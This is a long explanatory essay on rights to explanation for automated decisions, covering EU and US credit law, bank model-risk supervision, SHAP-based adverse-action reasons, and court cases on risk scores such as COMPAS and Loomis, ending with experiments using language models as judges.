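A lender may therefore be able to keep its formula from applicants, but not from everyone. This seems a reasonable compromise for a complicated model, but secrecy harms applicants more when the formula is a scorecard they could have used. The procedure is also slow. CK won the first judgment in October 2019, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. The contract in dispute was worth €10 a month, and few refused borrowers would pursue a case for that long without help.

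### The new right for consumer credit

The GDPR right applies only when a decision is fully automated or a score nearly determines it. The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers more decisions. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers rights whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Consumers keep these rights even if a loan officer considers the score carefully before refusing them.

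Under paragraph 8 of the article *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. As part of this, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply against the lender, so the consumer doesn't have to work out whether the lender or the credit agency made the decision.

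An EU refusal notice can contain less than a US one. The lender must tell the applicant about the refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also say so and explain the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. Paragraph 9 doesn't require the lender to give reasons at this stage. An EU applicant can get a better explanation than the brief list a US applicant usually gets with little effort, but may have to know to ask for it.

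The European Union also restricts what data lenders can use. An assessment must not rely on social networks or on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, and it can't be based only on credit history. The black box in the loan example would probably break the last rule, since it uses only a late payment and a card balance. A lender would have to consider income and expenses as well.

The directive doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage. It also works through national laws, so the exact procedure can differ between countries.

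### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness.

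Article 86 may already apply to credit scoring, although the starting date usually given is 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties of the companies that build and use them. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date.

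A lender could reply that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the rule making credit models high-risk has been postponed until then. The amending regulation doesn't resolve this.

Many existing models may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and they will probably argue that fitting the same kind of model to newer records isn't a significant design change.

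Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the AI Act became law questioned how much Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. The new directive has since narrowed Article 86's role further in consumer lending. It may matter most for mortgages, which the directive excludes, when a loan officer decides and treats the score as only one consideration.

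The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR should also apply to the article, and that lenders should provide explanations without waiting for a request. Providing explanations unprompted would fix a weakness, since applicants who don't know about the right won't use it. BEUC also wants explanations to help people find breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or poor testing. This would be hard under the present wording, which covers the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, because an applicant can know both without learning how the lender tested its model.

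### Whether technical explanations are good enough

Regulators and courts haven't approved a particular explanation method, so researchers have asked lawyers about the existing ones. For *The Explanation Dialogues* (2025), Laura State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision and gathered their views through a questionnaire and interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The paper also discusses the conflict of interest when a lender chooses the explanation, since the lender may prefer one that is hard to challenge.

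These are experts' opinions, not rulings, and a lender could write better explanations than the ones in the study. But the experts struggled with the study's explanations despite their legal training, so most applicants would probably find them even harder.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods don't fully satisfy them. Two of the main problems were that methods can't guarantee a correct explanation and don't indicate how confident the user should be in it. The lack of a guarantee is a serious problem under the GDPR, because the CJEU now requires companies to explain what they actually did. It is much less serious for a counterfactual that the lender has checked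 by running the model.

### Whether the law requires an interpretable model

None of these laws requires a lender to use an interpretable model, or to test whether one would be as accurate as a black box. Even the weaker of Rudin's two proposals would require that test. A lender can use a black box if it can give accurate principal reasons in the United States, or a clear and truthful explanation in the EU. Bank supervisors have their own rules about models, but those mainly address the risk to the bank.

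The laws make some black boxes harder to use lawfully. If a lender can't find out why its model refused someone, it can't write an accurate notice, and complexity is not an excuse under US or EU law. An interpretable model reduces this risk because the lender can take the reasons directly from the model, as with the points in the loan scorecard.

A readable model still doesn't automatically produce a lawful explanation. A large additive model would be too much to send to an applicant, so the lender would have to select the parts that mattered and describe them in plain language. The lender could make mistakes, just as it could with a black box, but an auditor could check the description against the model's curves.

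The harder problem for applicants is detecting a false explanation. CK had an unusually strong clue, because the agency's information described her as a good credit risk even though the phone company had just refused her. A false explanation that lists a late payment and a high card balance would look plausible to someone who has both.

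## What bank supervisors require and what lenders use

Applicants who are refused a loan can rarely tell whether the bank's stated reasons are the real ones. Bank supervisors have a much better chance, because they can ask for the model, the test results and a meeting with the people who built it. But their main job is to keep banks safe, so the faults they look for aren't always the ones that hurt applicants.

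### Model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from a wrong model or from the misuse of a sound one. For example, a lender misuses a model if it built the model on data from credit card customers and then relies on it to approve car loans.

Suppose the black box in the loan example estimates a 10% risk of default for 2,000 borrowers with one mark against them. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, as before, it expects a profit of $1 million from this group. If a recession raises their default rate to 25%, the lender loses $500,000 instead. None of these borrowers would have asked for an explanation, because the lender approved them all.

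Suppose the late payment on the refused applicant's record was somebody else's. The applicant's risk is then 10%, and the wrong refusal costs the lender an expected profit of $500, far too little for a supervisor to notice. The applicant needs to know which facts led to the refusal, while the supervisor needs to know how the model treats large groups of borrowers and whether the patterns it relies on will last through a recession.

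### From SR 11-7 to the guidance of 2026

In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. One of its main ideas was "effective challenge", which means skilled people with enough independence and influence should examine a model critically.

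SR 11-7 didn't specifically address machine learning, but explainability still mattered because reviewers had to judge whether a model's design was sound, which is hard if they can't see which patterns the model uses. Greenfield (2022), an OCC official, told Congress that the agency vigilantly supervised banks' use of AI. According to Compliance Chief 360's *Deputy*, Greenfield also said it was critical that bank staff can explain the outcomes.

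On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Orrick compares the two in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). These are the changes that matter most for credit models:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
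| What counts as a model | Any method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, with "mathematical" removed |
| Model risk | Harmful consequences, such as financial loss or legal liability | Harmful financial consequences |
| Independence of the people who check models | Detailed expectations about reporting lines and pay | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
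| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions interpretability only briefly. The agencies say that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore check a boosted-tree model partly by comparing it with another model, without claiming to understand every tree. This is a reasonable way to catch a programming error but a poor way to catch a misleading pattern in the records, because both models may have learned it.

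The agencies also treat complexity as a source of risk. They expect the most thorough checks where a complicated model supports a large or important part of the business, as a credit model often does. They accept that a bank may never see the code or data behind a model it buys from a vendor, but they still recommend that the bank learn how the vendor designed the model and keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

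The narrower definition of a model may exempt the simplest methods. A rule that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy falls outside the definition if the lender chose the rule without statistics. A scorecard probably still counts as a model because its builder fitted the points statistically, even though using it takes only simple arithmetic. A lender with a very short scorecard could argue that it isn't complex enough to count.

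The agencies say that non-compliance with the new guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to a commentary in American Banker.

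The OCC had already begun to relax its approach in October 2025, when it told community banks in *Model Risk Management* (2025) that they could decide how often and how thoroughly to check their models, in line with their risks. When it announced the April changes, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and legal compliance. Credit scoring now falls under the general guidance.

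The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic systems (those that take actions themselves), calling them too new and fast-changing, and planned to ask the public for information about them. The American Banker commentary approves of dropping rules designed for older statistical models, but warns that the agencies did not replace them.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. The framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the term in its title for everything that the law previously called artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. According to a footnote, it applies more to generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance covers the rest. Examiners would therefore use mainly the April guidance for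 a boosted-tree credit model, and mainly the November framework for a language model that reads loan applications.

Explainability is a small part of the OCC's supervisory framework. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists nine factors that a bank might use to rate a system's risk, and explainability is one of them. The others include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. Under the framework, a bank's legal duties stay the same even if opacity makes an outcome harder to explain.

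The OCC suggests rating a system's risk by its consequences and human oversight instead of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. Rudin would agree that the stakes matter most. But when the stakes are high, the OCC suggests tighter limits on what the system may do, closer human oversight and more independent checks, while Rudin would look for a readable model. The experiments with judges and apartment prices give little reason to expect human oversight alone to catch a model's mistakes.

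The OCC's framework is not binding on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC says it aims to encourage safety, soundness and innovation while treating all technologies alike.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, says the OCC's AI guidance leaves borrowers unprotected. It objects that a model may reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that banks can decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A week earlier, it had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

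US lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse credit, so the first demand is partly met. The call for audits seems more useful, because an auditor with access to the model can check whether those reasons are true.

Phillip Basil of Better Markets also complains that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports both complaints. The framework mentions boards only to say that they "may" set limits on AI risk and name the executives accountable for it. It also says that banks need not set separate limits for AI. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they could reasonably leave a bank unsure what an examiner will expect.

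### How large US banks build credit models

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (April 2026) describes in detail the practices inside banks under the old guidance. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote it with a group of banks that met under an OCC programme. The banks were describing their own work, and the paper has no figures for how many banks follow each practice.

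The models it discusses include boosted trees and neural networks. Some lenders strictly limit a model's complexity from the start. They may restrict the depth of the trees, allow only a few features to combine, or require predicted risk to only rise or only fall as a feature increases, unless there is a strong reason not to. Others allow more complexity and use post-hoc tools to find out what the model has learned, though most lenders combine the two approaches.

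Banks also tend to use fewer features than other lenders, some of which put thousands into a model. One reason is that a model with many features can fit chance patterns in old records. Another is that staff have to monitor data quality for every feature, so a feature that adds almost nothing to accuracy can still cost money.

Developers usually propose a complex model only if it predicts better than a simpler one, and some banks require a traditional model as a benchmark. Each bank decides for itself how much improvement justifies using the complex model.

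Some lenders keep logistic regression even when they adopt new data, such as bank account transactions. Its weights are visible, and staff and examiners already accept the usual ways of deriving reasons for a lending decision from them. A new kind of model may also require new software, new checks and people who understand both.

A lender can still use a black box to improve a scorecard. FinRegLab describes developers who start with many possible features and use post-hoc tools to narrow them down. If such a tool showed that late payments matter more when card balances are high, the lender could add that combination to its scorecard, like the pair term in the loan example, without ever using the black box on an applicant. The tool wouldn't need to be perfectly faithful, because the lender would test the new scorecard directly.

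FinRegLab also points out that some of the choices behind traditional models are hidden. Anyone can read the finished scorecard, but it doesn't show the reasons for its design. For example, a developer with four overlapping measures of a person's credit limits might put two in the model without knowing what each one captures or recording why the others were left out.

### Testing the reasons for a refusal

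When machine learning was new to credit, some lenders fitted a simple linear model to the outputs of a complex one and took the reasons for refusals from the simple model. FinRegLab says lenders now widely recognise this method as too inaccurate, and that nobody should use it for notices. This agrees with Rudin's warning about explanation models. Lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values, often using the SHAP software.

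Complex models often contain many versions of the same fact, which can crowd everything else off a notice. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the four features with the most points against an applicant all count recent late payments on cards. Because Shapley values add up, the lender can group similar features and sum their points:

| Reason | Number of features | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent late payments on cards | 4 | 0.7 |
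| Credit utilisation too high | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 1 | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 1 | 0.1 |

The applicant now learns about three more problems. But the lender's choice of groups affects which reasons appear, and a broad group can hide the fact that mattered to the decision.

The wording of a notice can also be wrong even if the points are right. Some models rate people who use very little of their credit as riskier than people who use a moderate amount. If such a person's notice said "credit usage too high", it would wrongly suggest that they use less. A lender can prevent this by requiring the model's predicted risk to rise with usage, but the model may then be less accurate for people who use little credit. The lender can instead create separate features for high and low usage.

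FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested several explanation tools on a range of underwriting models. They changed the features a tool had picked out for an applicant and measured how far and in which direction the credit score moved. If changing those features hardly affects the score, the tool has probably picked the wrong ones. The researchers also looked at whether the results were consistent and usable. Only some of the tools reliably found the features that mattered to individual predictions. Many of the tools based on SHAP did well.

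FinRegLab recommends a version of this test that banks can run on their own notices. The bank picks one of the reasons it gave a refused applicant and replaces all the features behind that reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. The bank repeats this with other good applicants and averages the results. It also tests reasons left off the notice, to check that they matter less.

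In the loan example, replacing the high card balance with a low one reduces the risk from 35% to 10%, so the balance belongs on the notice. This is a fall of 25 percentage points, compared with the 15 points that SHAP gave. A bank that checked only whether the score improved would accept the explanation and miss the difference.

This is good evidence that SHAP can help a lender choose the right reasons, as the law requires, but much weaker evidence that applicants can use the points to plan what to do next. FinRegLab also accepts that the test can't establish the whole truth, because the same problem may show up in several features that the bank hasn't grouped together.

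### What surveys of lenders show

According to FinRegLab, banks doubt they can manage the risks of generative AI, so they don't widely use it to decide on loans. The 13 banks in the European supervisors' workshops relied mainly on tree-based models and didn't report using generative AI to score credit.

A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries seems to contradict this. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 82% said their organisations already used generative AI for decision-making, and that 63% would use a black box if it performed better than an explainable model. About three quarters expected AI to make risk and credit decisions on its own at a large scale by 2031.

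The research came from FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. SAS sells risk and compliance software and Microsoft sells AI, so both benefit if banks believe AI is spreading quickly and their controls are inadequate. "Decision-making" could include an employee asking a chatbot to summarise a file. The 63% describes what people said they would be willing to do, not what their banks' risk departments would allow. *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* (Lu, 2026) is more cautious about automation, and in it a chief risk officer says that governance limits how far automation can go.

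Marilin Pikaro of the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, said in an interview for the same survey that a bank shouldn't adopt AI faster than it can learn to manage the risks, however attractive the use.

### Whether supervision favours interpretable models

US supervisors don't require interpretable models or officially prefer them. A bank can satisfy the guidance with a black box if it documents its choices, tests the model thoroughly and monitors the results. Complexity makes this work more expensive, so supervision gives banks some reason to keep their models simple. Banks are supervised more closely than other lenders and tend to use fewer features, which is consistent with this. It doesn't prove that supervision is the cause, because banks also have different customers and more to lose from a failed model.

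The pressure probably affects small lenders most. Much of the cost of checking a model is about the same for ten thousand applicants as for a million, so a large bank can more easily recover that cost through better predictions. The 2026 guidance mostly leaves out banks with $30 billion or less in assets, which removes some of the pressure on smaller lenders.

The comparison with a simpler benchmark comes close to Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. But the bank's benchmark may be an ordinary logistic regression. If boosted trees beat it, the bank can justify using them without trying an additive model that might have done as well. The results also go only to the bank's staff and perhaps its examiners, while Rudin wants outsiders to see them too.

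Supervisors could ask for a better benchmark without a new law. According to Tolomia (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, though mainly to gather facts. An examiner could also ask which interpretable models the bank tried and how much accuracy it would lose by using the best one. But under the April guidance, a bank that had tried none would not face criticism for that alone. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent limits on criticising banks because of growing risks from AI, especially cyberattacks, rather than the treatment of loan applicants.

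## Risk scores and automated decisions in courts

Unlike bank examiners, who can ask to see a lender's model, defendants usually can't see how a risk score was calculated. What the law lets them demand depends largely on how much the score influenced the decision. Some scores are just one piece of evidence for a judge to weigh. Others come with a recommendation that judges usually follow, and judges in Dane County did so about three quarters of the time. Very occasionally, an automated system makes the ruling.

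If an official always follows a score, the score is in effect the decision. For this reason, the EU's highest court treated SCHUFA's credit scores as decisions. US courts have no general rule of this kind, so they have worked out case by case what people can demand when a secret score counts against them.

### What COMPAS measures

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff choose supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending.

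*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the calculation as far as Northpointe's documentation reveals it. The questionnaire has 137 items, which the program groups into subscales such as substance abuse. Each score is a weighted sum of some subscales, the person's current age and their age at first arrest, but the documentation doesn't give the weights. The general score uses only 26 of the items, plus the two ages.

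In 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it mattered, because COMPAS's weights were secret. With a published scorecard, Rodriguez could have corrected the answer and added up the points again.

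### ProPublica and the replies

In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with high scores were rearrested. Both sides can be right, as this invented example shows:

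| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested among those rated high risk | 360 of 600 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Rearrested among those rated low risk | 120 of 400 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Rated high risk among those not rearrested | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Rated low risk among those rearrested | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

Northpointe defends the score on the grounds that a high rating means a 60% chance of rearrest in either group. ProPublica objects that people in group A who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have been rated high as those in group B. The gap arises because 48% of group A is rearrested, compared with 39% of group B. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score can't equalise all of these percentages at once, so somebody has to choose which ones matter most. The rates may differ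 partly because police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour.

ProPublica also claimed that COMPAS depended on race, relying on the linear model that Rudin criticises as an unfaithful explanation. That model assumed a linear relationship between age and the score.

To test the assumption, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for the lowest score at each age. That score should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the safest answers to everything else, so it should show what age alone contributes. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. The lowest raw general score (before conversion to the 1–10 scale) fell by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65. A straight line fitted to such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest people. If the youngest defendants are disproportionately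 Black, analysts can wrongly attribute the difference to race.

After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They couldn't confirm their reconstruction because only Northpointe has the formula. They also had none of the data on work, education and drug use, including answers to a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which could easily differ by race.

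*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that ProPublica's findings were not validated. That criticism is fair for ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works but too strong for the error rates, which ProPublica could calculate without knowing the formula. Those rates don't show that COMPAS used race, though. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was just as unfair by the same measure.

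### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

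Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), with Justice Ann Walsh Bradley writing the opinion.

Loomis mainly argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record in the COMPAS report, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This reply seems inadequate. According to Northpointe's own documentation, the general score also depends on 22 answers about work, education and drug use. Even if every answer is right, the formula may give some of them too much weight.

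He also argued that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group and not as an individual. The court agreed that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. The state's corrections department admits that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court thought a score could still help a judge who also considered other facts.

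Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS used gender. The two sides couldn't agree on how, because the formula was secret. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender.

The court did restrict how judges can use the scores. A judge may consider one when looking for low-risk people to divert from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community, or setting conditions of supervision. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or the length of the sentence, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

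- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
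- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The warnings advise judges to be careful but include no guidance on how. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still can't tell whether an 8 should have been a 5. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the supreme court itself had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She called the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake.

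Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to maintain, because any factor that carries weight will decide some close cases. The trial judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, which would mean that it neither harmed Loomis nor helped the judge.

### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas took a different view of a secret formula in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). From 2011 the district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and kept its method secret, even from the district.

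The court didn't believe the district's claim that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. The district had made low scores an official ground for not renewing contracts, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Under earlier rulings, teachers facing dismissal must get the reasons in enough detail to show any error. The court found that these teachers couldn't show errors in their scores. Their own expert had much more access to the software than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The court relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers needed to test the samples themselves, so knowing the laboratory's general methods was not enough.

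The court said that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. It didn't order SAS to publish its formula.

| | *Loomis* | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Liberty | A job |
| What the person could check | Answers about his criminal record, and the scores | A list of linked pupils, limited test data, and the score |
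| How much the court thought the score counted | Little or not at all | Enough to threaten dismissal |
| Result | Sentence upheld | Claim allowed to proceed to trial |

It seems strange that the teachers had better protection for their jobs than Loomis had for his liberty. This is partly because the courts saw the scores as playing very different roles. The teachers also had less to prove, since at that stage they needed only enough evidence to justify a trial. The case never went to trial because the district settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge them.

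Each Houston teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, so one mistake could change scores throughout the district. Checking a score would have required everyone's data as well as a readable formula.

The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for dismissal. The court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Its ruling therefore protected the teachers' ability to check the calculation but did not require a good formula, so a published scorecard that predicted badly could have been allowed.

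### A right to a glass box

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that defendants should have a right to interpretable AI in all criminal cases. They apply Rudin's points about errors and accuracy to constitutional rights. If a black box predicts no better than an interpretable model, they argue, the government gains nothing from opacity that could justify the risk to defendants. They conclude that the government should have to produce strong evidence before it uses a black box.

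This reverses the burden that some courts have put on the defence. In a 2022 case about DNA software, New York's highest court required the defendant to show a particular need for access. It accepted validation studies as evidence of reliability, although the developer had taken part in many of them. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court refused access to similar software, reasoning that nobody could sell it if it were available for free.

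Other courts have ordered disclosure. After a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner disclose the code of its DNA software, people found problems with its accuracy, and the city stopped using it. In 2019 a state judge ruled that relying on this software had been an error. The judge noted that for samples with DNA from four or more people, estimates of the chance of a wrong conclusion reached 50% or more.

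These cases support disclosure more clearly than they support interpretable models. Experts who can read the code and run tests may find serious faults in a program that no juror could follow. A right to inspect and test the software might therefore achieve much of what Garrett and Rudin want without ruling out complicated tools. But many defendants can't afford an expert to inspect the software, while any defence lawyer can check a short scorecard.

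A more serious objection concerns accuracy. There is good evidence that interpretable models predict rearrest as well as black boxes do, but facial recognition starts from pixels, and nobody has shown that an interpretable model can match faces equally well. Garrett and Rudin (2023) nevertheless argue for interpretable models in forensic AI too, with a "substantial burden" on the government to justify a black box. A police force with good evidence could meet that burden and keep its software, so the right to an interpretable model would be weakest for the tools that are hardest to challenge.

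In *Opening the Black Box*, an essay on race and incarceration, Eaglin warns against focusing too narrowly on reforming particular technologies. The warning also applies to readable scores. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more recorded arrests, and a scorecard that counts arrests will give them more points. Everyone can see that rule in a readable scorecard, but someone still has to change it.

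### The judge's duty to give reasons

Judges have to explain their decisions whether or not they use a model. Bradley explains that in Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining why has misused the court's discretion. The explanation must connect the facts to the aims of the sentence. US federal law also requires judges to state their reasons for a sentence in open court, and the European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair trial. Without reasons, a defendant doesn't know what to dispute and an appeal court has little to review.

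Suppose a judge is sentencing a 20-year-old man for burglary and a model predicts that he will be rearrested. The judge could offer four things as reasons:

| Offered as a reason | What it explains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "His score is 8 out of 10" | Only that the model rates him as risky | The facts behind the score, and why they justify the sentence |
| SHAP points for his age and record | Roughly what raised the score | The exact rule, and why the risk justifies the sentence |
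| "He is a man aged 18 to 20" (from the three-rule list) | Exactly why the model predicts rearrest | Why the risk justifies the sentence |
| A judgment written by a language model | Possibly everything the law asks for | Evidence that these reasons led to the decision |

A score alone clearly fails. SHAP points are better, but the man could misread them, just as the refused loan applicant could.

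The rule list is completely faithful to the model, which exposes a problem with using gender. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender, so a judge could hardly write that the man is going to prison partly because he is male. Yet the *Loomis* court accepted gender inside a secret formula because it improved accuracy. With a readable model, courts would have to confront this inconsistency, which is a good argument for using one.

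Even a faithful explanation of a prediction gives only part of the reason for a sentence, because judges also sentence people to punish them and to deter others. The chance of rearrest doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the relevance, strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool they consider, which would at least connect the score to the sentence. Bail decisions depend much more on prediction, so a scorecard could supply more of the judge's reasons.

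A language model can write fluent legal prose about punishment, deterrence and risk, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. A judge can avoid this problem by deciding the case first and using the model to draft the explanation. If the model also proposes the result, the judge has to work through the reasons and accept them. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of arrangement, which they call "simulated judgments". The model contributes to the opinion, while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. A busy judge who signs a persuasive draft after a quick reading would not really have that control.

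### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or didn't. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not much by precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had done in the same experiment. Changing the prompt failed to make it act more like the judges.

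Eric Posner discussed further experiments in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

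Whether this makes the models better judges depends on the case. If the law leaves no room for sympathy, judges who are swayed by it make an error that the model avoids. In sentencing, where the law often allows mercy, ignoring sympathetic facts could be an error. Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Consistency also has a drawback, because a court system that used one model everywhere would repeat its mistakes in every similar case.

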